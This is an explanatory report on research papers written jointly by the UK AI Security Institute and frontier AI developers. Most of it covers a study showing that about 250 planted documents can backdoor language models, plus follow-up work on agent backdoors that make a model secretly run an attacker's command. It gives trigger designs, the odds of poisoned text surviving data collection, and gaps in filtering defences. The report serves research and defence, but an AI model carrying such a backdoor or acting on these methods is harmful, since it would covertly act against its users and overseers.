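# Research papers written jointly by the UK AI Security Institute and frontier AI developers

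## The institute, the developers and what counts as a joint paper

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government's research and testing body for advanced artificial intelligence. It works mostly on the models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its researchers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, try to break the safeguards that should prevent this, and study whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Some of them also write research papers with the companies' staff. A joint paper is one whose named authors include staff from both AISI and a frontier developer.

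This is an odd arrangement for a public testing body, and it follows from the job ministers have given AISI. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI said AISI's purposes were to understand the capabilities and risks of the most advanced systems, work with developers to strengthen security and alignment before release, and ground government policy in independent evidence (Narayan, 2026). AISI must therefore help companies secure their models while giving the government an independent view of those same companies. How well these two roles fit together depends a good deal on what AISI can demand from a company and what it has to ask for.

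### Status, staff and money

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, traces the institute to a meeting in Downing Street earlier that year between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Beaumont (2025), writing as AISI's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, connects the new name with a clearer and more focused remit.

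The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, announced that the government would divide the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister. Most descriptions of AISI are out of date because they still place it in DSIT. The 2025 joint papers all date from when AISI was part of DSIT.

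In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) says AISI has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. DSIT's research and development plans allot AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the four years to 2029/30. Inflation will reduce the value of a flat cash budget, and the cost of training frontier models is not falling. The transfer to the Cabinet Office may also have changed the figures. The Star reports total government backing of £360 million but gives no period, so its figure can't be compared directly with DSIT's.

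This is a lot of money by government standards. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to the same article. AI companies have far more to spend. Below its senior leadership, AISI pays up to £145,000 a year, and many of its researchers gave up packages worth millions to join. AISI says on its website that its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some of the people on the two sides of a joint paper have been colleagues before.

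### No power to compel access

As of mid-November 2026, AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and changing this would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in its 18 November report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents, nor does it oblige anyone to act when AISI and a company reach different conclusions about safety.

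The government has started work on legislation, but accounts differ on how far it would go. In October it proposed adding AI measures to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October that would help the government learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, apparently writing about the same amendment, gives it a much broader reading, in which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Smith was arguing against the clause, so that reading calls for some caution.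 Both accounts describe proposed powers, and the committee still considered the gap open a month later.

The voluntary arrangement does not guarantee AISI access to new models. In April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over fears that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks, AISI was the only non-American government body to get access, and it published findings within six days. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. By then, Anthropic had kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI.

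The White House soon backed down. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models early. The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the gap between the first press report and the report of the reversal. The real interruption was probably somewhat longer, because Anthropic had held back a model before the story broke.

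None of these accounts mentions joint research, and a paper about small models that its authors trained for the purpose would not have needed a pre-release model. But joint research and pre-release access both depend on a company's goodwill, and a foreign government can ask even a willing company to stop.

### What a researcher can study from outside

The institute is a government laboratory with over a hundred technical staff, but it still needs developers' goodwill, partly for technical reasons. Explaining those reasons requires a few terms that recur in all the papers.

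A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training means adjusting the numbers used in that calculation, which are called parameters or weights. A large model has many billions of them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer runs a vast body of text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that really do come next get a higher probability. The quantity to push down is the average loss:

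L = −(1/D) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the sum runs over all of them. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. If the probability was one in a hundred, the token adds 4.6. The model picks up facts and habits during this stage because they lower the loss; nobody writes them in by hand. The contents of the training text therefore matter a lot, and someone who can slip documents into it may be able to change how the model behaves.

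Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a model that only predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the model's parameters can also fine-tune it, including to remove those refusals.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, making the prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model of 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²² operations. Making both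 the model and the text ten times larger multiplies the compute by a hundred. An experiment that pretrains many models from scratch, as a study of training data often must, needs someone with access to a lot of computers.

The last distinction is between open and closed weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on machines the developer controls. Outsiders send it text and get text back, and sometimes the developer also lets them fine-tune it through an interface without seeing the parameters.

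AISI needs no permission to evaluate an open-weight model. In July 2026 it published a preliminary assessment, made with CAISI, of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. The drawback of relying only on such models is that they trail the frontier. In another 2026 evaluation, AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap has narrowed, at least on cyber tasks, from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

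Only the company behind a closed model can provide access to its unreleased models and internal safeguards, or explain how the model was built. AISI's staff have attacked the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, which they could hardly have done without the companies' cooperation. Knowledge of how a model was built is the hardest to get. According to The Star, AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. They can measure what a finished model does, but to learn which part of the training data produced a behaviour, they must either persuade the developer to work with them or train their own models and hope that the results carry over.

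### Four kinds of output

News reports and AISI's own summaries tend not to distinguish between different kinds of AISI publications. Beaumont, for instance, mentions red-teaming for biological risks "with OpenAI and Anthropic" and a study of data poisoning "with Anthropic" in the same paragraph. In the red-teaming, AISI's staff attacked the companies' safeguards so that the companies could repair them, while the poisoning study was shared research that led to a paper. This difference matters a great deal for judging independence.

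Some joint papers report experiments that AISI and a developer ran as one project. For example, in the data-poisoning study of October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, examined how many planted documents it takes to give a model a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a project like this, the company can influence the design, the computing, the analysis and the wording.

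Other joint papers present an argument or a mathematical result, with little or no new experimental work. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that developers should preserve the ability to read the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. The paper has authors from AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, work on the theory of having AI systems debate each other so that a weaker judge can check their claims. Irving is AISI's chief scientist and formerly worked at Google DeepMind, where his two co-authors worked when the paper came out. Readers can check a proof or weigh an argument without access to anyone's model, so a company's involvement in such a paper raises less concern about hidden data. There is more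 reason to ask whether the conclusions were limited to those all the signatories could accept.

An access-based report has only AISI authors and concerns a model that a developer let them test. AISI's April 2026 evaluation of the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview is an example. The company still decided whether and when the test could happen. A few cases are borderline. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment, so those reports are joint work between two governments rather than between a government and a developer.

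The rest of AISI's collaborative research has partners that are not frontier developers. The main example is the 2025 paper on filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data. AISI (2025), in a preview of its work for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, names the partner as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains and publishes open models. People sometimes mistake this for a paper with Anthropic. The two are easy to confuse because the filtering and poisoning studies came out within about two months of each other and both concern pretraining data. Anthropic also published separate work on filtering that summer. AISI also ran a large public competition to break AI agents with Gray Swan AI, a security company. Gray Swan does not train frontier models, so a paper with it is not a joint paper in the sense used here.

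### The joint papers

Three papers clearly meet the definition.

| Date | Paper | Frontier developers among the authors' employers | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras | Google DeepMind | Debate between AI systems as a way to supervise them | Theory |
| July 2025 | Korbak and colleagues | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | Reading a model's chain of thought to monitor it | Argument |
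| October 2025 | The data-poisoning study | Anthropic, alongside the Alan Turing Institute | Backdoors planted through pretraining data | Shared experiments |

The entry for the poisoning study is based on AISI's own posts, and the other two are based on where the authors worked when the papers appeared. An author's earlier employer does not count, because much of what AISI publishes alone would then qualify as joint.

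The list may well be incomplete, especially for 2026. AISI's index of its posts runs to late October of that year and identifies no 2026 paper as co-written with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere. This is only weak evidence that no such paper exists, because the index has no author lists and only occasionally names partners. AISI's summaries also differ on partners. For example, the index credits the poisoning study to AISI, Anthropic and the Turing, while Beaumont mentions only Anthropic. There is also some reason to expect more joint papers, because the partnership that AISI and Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 provides for joint publications, and in May 2026 AISI began a collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

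## The data-poisoning study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute

Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so someone who wants to corrupt a future model can post documents written for that purpose and hope that a developer collects them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an attacker must supply a fixed share of the training data, as earlier researchers had assumed, or a fixed number of documents. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the co-authors, announced the paper on 9 October 2025 and named their own group at Oxford as a fourth partner. The paper appears to have remained a preprint, since the Oxford group's publication page lists no conference or journal for it and researchers who built on the work a year later still cited it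 as a preprint.

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had shown that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining text can plant backdoors. At the document length that Souly and colleagues used, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for a model of 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens, and about 155,000 for a model of 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens. A larger training set is therefore a defence if the attacker must control a fixed share of the text, because the attacker has to produce more documents. If a fixed number of documents is enough, that defence disappears, and collecting more web text only gives the attacker more places to publish them.

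Larger models might be harder to poison because they train on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, or easier because they learn more from each example. To find out which effect was stronger, the researchers pretrained models of several sizes on poisoned data.

### Seventy-two models

The researchers planted documents in which random text followed a trigger phrase. They wanted a model that writes normally until the phrase appears in its input and then produces gibberish. They chose gibberish because it can be detected straight after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests would be more worrying, but a model fresh from pretraining has not learned to refuse anything, so it will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger. A tester would have to put every model through safety training before finding out whether such a backdoor worked.

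The team pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 to be roughly the best use of a given amount of compute. This ratio is called "Chinchilla-optimal", after the model in their paper. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount of text, which makes eight combinations of size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text, and repeated each of the resulting 24 configurations with three random seeds because chance can affect the outcome of training. This produced 72 models. Nine of them had 13 billion parameters, and each of those took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, by the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter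 per token.

Halfway through training, every model with 250 poisoned documents in its training data has processed about 125 of them, whatever its size. By then the 13-billion-parameter model has also processed more than twenty times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one. If learning the backdoor depends on the share of poisoned documents in the data, the large model should learn it much later or not at all. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, both models should learn it at about the same point in training.

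### How the team measured gibberish

The measure of success was perplexity, which expresses how improbable the tokens in a piece of text are:

PPL = exp(average loss per token)

The loss is the same one that pretraining reduces, computed on the text being measured. If the model assigned every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, and at one in five hundred it would be 500. Fluent text has low perplexity because it is fairly predictable from word to word, while random text has very high perplexity.

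The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts kept out of training, with and without the trigger phrase, and compared the perplexities. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success, based only on their judgement from reading samples that the output had visibly degraded at that point. The choice of threshold hardly affects the result because the runs fell into two widely separated groups.

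The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, when the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200. It also worked with 500. Output without the trigger stayed normal throughout.

Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion. The table lists these shares and the number of documents that a 0.1% share would require. Its last column gives approximate values from the curves that Anthropic published with its own account of the study.

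| Model size | Training text | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% | Rise in perplexity late in training, 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 7,100 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | 23,800 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 83,300 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 155,000 | 400–500 |

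The smallest model had by far the highest share of poison in its data, but its backdoor was the weakest and the last to appear. The older assumption implies the opposite. With 500 poisoned documents, the differences between model sizes mostly disappeared, and all four curves ended between about 355 and 460.

The team tested three numbers of poisoned documents, and the widely quoted figure of 250 was the smallest that worked. The actual threshold for this attack lies somewhere between 100 and 250. In the two largest models, the output began to break down after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which suggests that 100 was almost enough.

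In the main runs, model size and training text grew together, so the flat result could come from two effects cancelling out. Extra clean text may weaken the poison, while extra parameters may make the model learn it faster. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that size may be helping the attacker. The runs with half and double the text separate the two effects, but only for the two smallest models and over a fourfold range. If the effects do cancel, a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text might be better protected than the main result suggests.

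### Separating the number from the share

The supporting experiments help isolate the effect of the amount of clean data, because they change that amount while keeping the model the same. Most of them use a different backdoor, in which the trigger makes a model switch from English to German.

For pretraining, the team used Pythia 6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI. Its developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, so other researchers can resume training from any of them. Souly and colleagues resumed it about halfway through and varied the share of poisoned samples between 0.1% and 5%. The effect of the poisoning again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had processed, with one exception. Training proceeds in batches, which are groups of text sequences that the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Each poisoned sample had less effect when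 many were concentrated in a few batches. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, and that extra samples within a single adjustment add little.

They also took checkpoints from a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through Pythia's training, and fed each one batches of only poisoned samples. Four batches were enough every time, although the last checkpoint had already processed four times as much clean text as the first. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences, so four of them contain about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250. Packing the poison so densely into batches presumably explains part of the gap. The required number seems to stay constant within one set-up but can be very different in another.

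In the fine-tuning experiments, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when they increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They repeated this with GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune. In the language-switching version, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the attack's success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

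An appendix puts a formula to the GPT-3.5 results. If S is the success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples, then

S ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

and solving for β gives

β ≈ log[log(n/2) / log(1/S)] / log(1/0.9)

The formula puts dataset size inside two logarithms, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, at any success rate. The team found the formula by automated search and warned that others would fit about as well, so its exact form means little. In these experiments, though, dataset size had almost no practical effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

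The training settings had a much larger effect. The learning rate controls how far each batch moves the parameters. Lowering it by a factor of 16 in the GPT-3.5 experiments raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

The order of the data also mattered. When the Llama model was trained on all the poisoned examples before any clean ones, 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Continued pretraining on clean data also weakened the backdoor in Pythia, but slowly, and at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Clean data can therefore remove a backdoor when it comes after the poisoned data, even though it does little when the two are mixed together. This is relevant to commercial models, because their developers always follow pretraining with further training on data they choose.

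### From gibberish to a working attack

Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training, but they ran a small simulation of it, described in an appendix. They took models with the language-switching backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for teaching good behaviour. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. The test favoured the defender because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, and a real developer would not. Still, it is the paper's only direct evidence on how later safety training affects these backdoors, and it suggests that the training would remove them.

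The partners gave the public different accounts of the finding's scope. Anthropic limited it to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The AI Security Institute's much shorter post, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, gave the theft of sensitive data as an example of what backdoors can do and concluded that attacks may be easier than people believed. It did not mention that the backdoor in the experiments produced gibberish. Anthropic emphasised the study's limits and the institute emphasised the danger, roughly as one might expect of a company and a public body, but Anthropic's account is more accurate.

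*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that getting models of up to 13 billion parameters to output gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Experiments from 2026 support this objection, but they also support parts of the original claim.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to fine-tune a backdoor into Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The backdoor makes an agent use a tool without the user's knowledge. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the 2025 paper, so this is a weaker test of the principle. The backdoor needed at least ten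 times as many poisoned examples as the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The models and training methods also differ, so the more complicated behaviour may not explain the whole gap.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a complete attack. The team included Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, two of Anthropic's authors on the 2025 paper, but nobody from AISI. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. This took three more stages of training, all on clean data: example answers, human preferences, and tasks with checkable results. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command.

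When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the backdoor survived all three stages. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command in about half of all single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts. With the other trigger, it produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only about 10% of prompts. The simulation in the 2025 appendix, where a little corrective training removed the backdoor, was therefore too reassuring, because training not aimed at a backdoor can leave it in place.

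With 250 documents, however, the agent never produced the command in five tests across the three model sizes. These documents were much shorter than those in the 2025 study. The poisoning rates imply about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them hold about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 for the same number in 2025. The runs with 2,500 documents are closer in total tokens to the 2025 attack, which reliably produced gibberish, but in those runs the agent produced the command on at most 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each.

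The results from Hu and colleagues also don't show that a larger fixed number of poisoned documents works across model sizes. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the attack's success rate after all the training stages was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and at the 0.1% poisoning rate three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8% to 20%, so the differences could be due to chance. A proper test would repeat the 2025 design with a harmful behaviour and full post-training, which would be expensive.

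It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that success rose with model size, from 13% to 52% to 93% with the better trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, then gave the models ordinary instruction training. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The results may differ because a general bias can show up in any conversation, so later training may correct it, while a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. The models in both studies are also tiny by commercial standards, so extending either trend to frontier models is guesswork.

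The 2025 pretraining runs also used limited amounts of text, with at most 260 billion tokens in a dataset and 40 tokens per parameter. Meta put the pretraining data for Llama 3.1 at about 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version that Souly and colleagues used in their fine-tuning tests. In a dataset of that size, the 250 documents would have a share almost sixty times smaller than the smallest the team tested. The flat trend in their results gives some reason to expect the attack to keep working at that scale, and the fine-tuning results give a little more. But model size and data grew together in the pretraining runs, and nobody has tested the attack by pretraining a small model on this much text.

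### Why clean text might fail to dilute poison

An intuitive explanation is that the trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text. Training on clean documents improves the model's general command of language but provides no examples of what should follow that phrase, so it does little to weaken the association. Several theoretical papers from 2026 try to make ideas like this precise.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly, in which a classifier has to tell two groups of data points apart. The attacker takes a fraction π of the examples in one group, adds a pattern to them and gives them the wrong label. If the classifier can only weigh features it already has, the pattern strength the attacker needs grows as π^(−1/2), so reducing π a hundredfold requires a pattern ten times stronger. If the classifier can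 learn new features, as modern networks do, it learns to detect the attacker's pattern. The required strength then grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction requires a pattern about three times stronger.

Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with the 2025 finding, but it explains only part of that finding. When the number of poisoned documents stays fixed and the dataset grows, the poisoned fraction π shrinks towards zero, and the attacker in their model has to strengthen the trigger to compensate. Souly and colleagues never changed the trigger. The exponent would have to be zero to match their result, so the theory is missing something about language models or about training on a finite set of documents.

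Other kinds of damage do seem to depend on the share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) deals with how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text when part of its training data is corrupt. It measures this as the relative rise in perplexity:

Δ(ε) = P(poisoned)/P(clean) − 1 ≈ C εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and the exponent a depends on the model and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything would therefore still have to corrupt more text as the dataset grows. If the fixed number applies at all, it applies only to hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off.

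*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. The researchers instructed a model to answer in German, then asked it to write lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German, and the copy still answered in English. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to no others.

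They explain this with a small statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the task (writing numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the fine-tuned model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it attaches the trait to the more prominent one, the task. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. The fraction of the trait that carries over to conversations with the trigger is

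L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c stand for the model's resistance to attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples it is about 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated to the poison, q is zero and L stays near the bottom however much of it there is.

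This only partly supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples is all that matters. In the same German experiment, the backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples to appear, even with plenty of clean data. The effect also weakened again once an average batch held less than one poisoned example. In the 2025 pretraining runs, nearly every batch must have been free of poison, yet the models still learned the backdoors, so the fine-tuning result doesn't carry over directly. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. Their finding does mean that a developer who checks a suspicious set of examples by training on it alone may see nothing wrong.

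### Getting poison into the data and keeping it out

The 2025 experiments started with the poisoned documents already in the training set. A real attacker would first have to get them past the software that collects web pages and the filters that discard most of what it finds. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of this for text posted as public comments on other people's websites. They simulated the process on stored copies of web pages, without posting anything. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, the software extracted the comment text in 71.9% of those cases, and 5.5% of the extracted pages survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.13% chance that the text reaches the training set.

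At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset must try to poison roughly 190,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider it feasible with automated posting. They take the figure of 250 from Souly and colleagues, but the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, a few per cent of the length of the documents in that 2025 study. Nobody has shown that 250 texts that short would be enough, so an attacker could need many more attempts.

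Some defences work well against the exact attack in the 2025 paper but less well against other kinds of poisoning. Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish-type poison, as one would expect, since random tokens have no meaning to preserve. About two thirds of planted claims in ordinary prose survived. Filters for strange text would presumably have the same weakness.

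A backdoor can also be removed after training, but the resulting loss of accuracy is harder to establish than published figures suggest. Testers usually compare a poisoned model's accuracy before and after the repair and attribute the difference to the removal. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight such repairs to image classifiers that had no working backdoor. Seven still lowered accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.7 percentage points, and the eighth wrecked most of the models. Much of the accuracy loss attributed to removing a backdoor may therefore come from altering the model, whether or not it has a backdoor.

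When it released the study, Anthropic argued that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to a set of documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. It added that the finding helps attackers little, since their main difficulty is getting any text into a training set, and an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because in the Pythia experiments the model learned less from each poisoned sample when the samples were densely packed. One very long page may therefore be a poor substitute for many scattered ones.

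The advantage of moving second also depends on knowing what to look for. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues built performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never produced the attacker's command without the trigger. When a few hundred or a few thousand documents are enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues therefore place more trust in controls on the finished agent: running it in a closed environment with few permissions, checking its commands before they execute, and asking a person to confirm the risky ones. These controls can stop a bad command even if nobody has found the poison, but they don't protect against backdoors that do harm through the text a model writes.

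## The study of pretraining data filtering with EleutherAI

Filters can also remove text that nobody planted. Scientific papers and web pages contain genuine knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and a developer may prefer that a model never learns it. In August 2025, two months before the poisoning study, AISI and EleutherAI published *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on this kind of filtering. The researchers removed certain biology text from the training data of several models and then tried to teach the models what they had missed.

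The study shows what AISI can do with pretraining data when it works with a non-profit laboratory instead of a frontier developer. Its ten authors came from EleutherAI, AISI and Gal's group at Oxford, and three of them, Davies, Gal and Robert Kirk, also worked on the poisoning study. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) published a shorter, peer-reviewed version of *Deep Ignorance* at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

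### Why open-weight models lose their safeguards

Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, either by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase the model's knowledge of a subject. A company that keeps a model on its own machines can also screen users' prompts and the model's answers. EleutherAI argues in *Deep Ignorance*, its blog post about the study, that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people use the model through an interface the developer monitors.

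With an open-weight model, a user can delete the screening software and fine-tune the model on anything. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (each a single adjustment of the parameters) undid the safeguard. This is probably because these safeguards change how the model responds but leave the knowledge in its parameters, so the attacker has very little to teach it. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

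If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it from the beginning. The experiment measured how much harder that is.

### Two stages of filtering

The researchers used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that they could test safely. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions, written by experts, about biology that is related to weapons risk but harmless in itself. The WMDP team also collected 24,453 scientific papers on these topics, and the filter was meant to remove similar documents.

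The first stage is a keyword list. The team had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers and check in a second pass that each term was relevant. They discarded terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training set. This stage passed 91.58% of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents and flagged the other 35 million or so.

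In the second stage, a small classifier scores each flagged document between 0 and 1. The team built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a text-classification model, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the team also used a model to rewrite some of them as lectures, articles and exams, to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge on an ordinary web page. The team discarded any document that scored above 0.0105. They set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping harmful text.

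The keyword list needs a second stage because it raises so many false alarms. In one test it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as a weakness of the study's classifier, but they describe only the keyword list.

The two main filtered models hardly used the classifier, though. Training began with pretraining on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by "annealing" on 50 billion tokens with more academic and instructional material. In pretraining, the team filtered the data for both models with the keyword list alone, removing every flagged document (8.42% of the total). In annealing, the team again removed every flagged document for the model with the strong filter (9.36%). For the model with the weak filter, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents,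 and the team removed only 4.96% of documents and replaced them with ones that the classifier had cleared. None of the other combinations covered in an appendix was best at both removing the target knowledge and preserving everything else.

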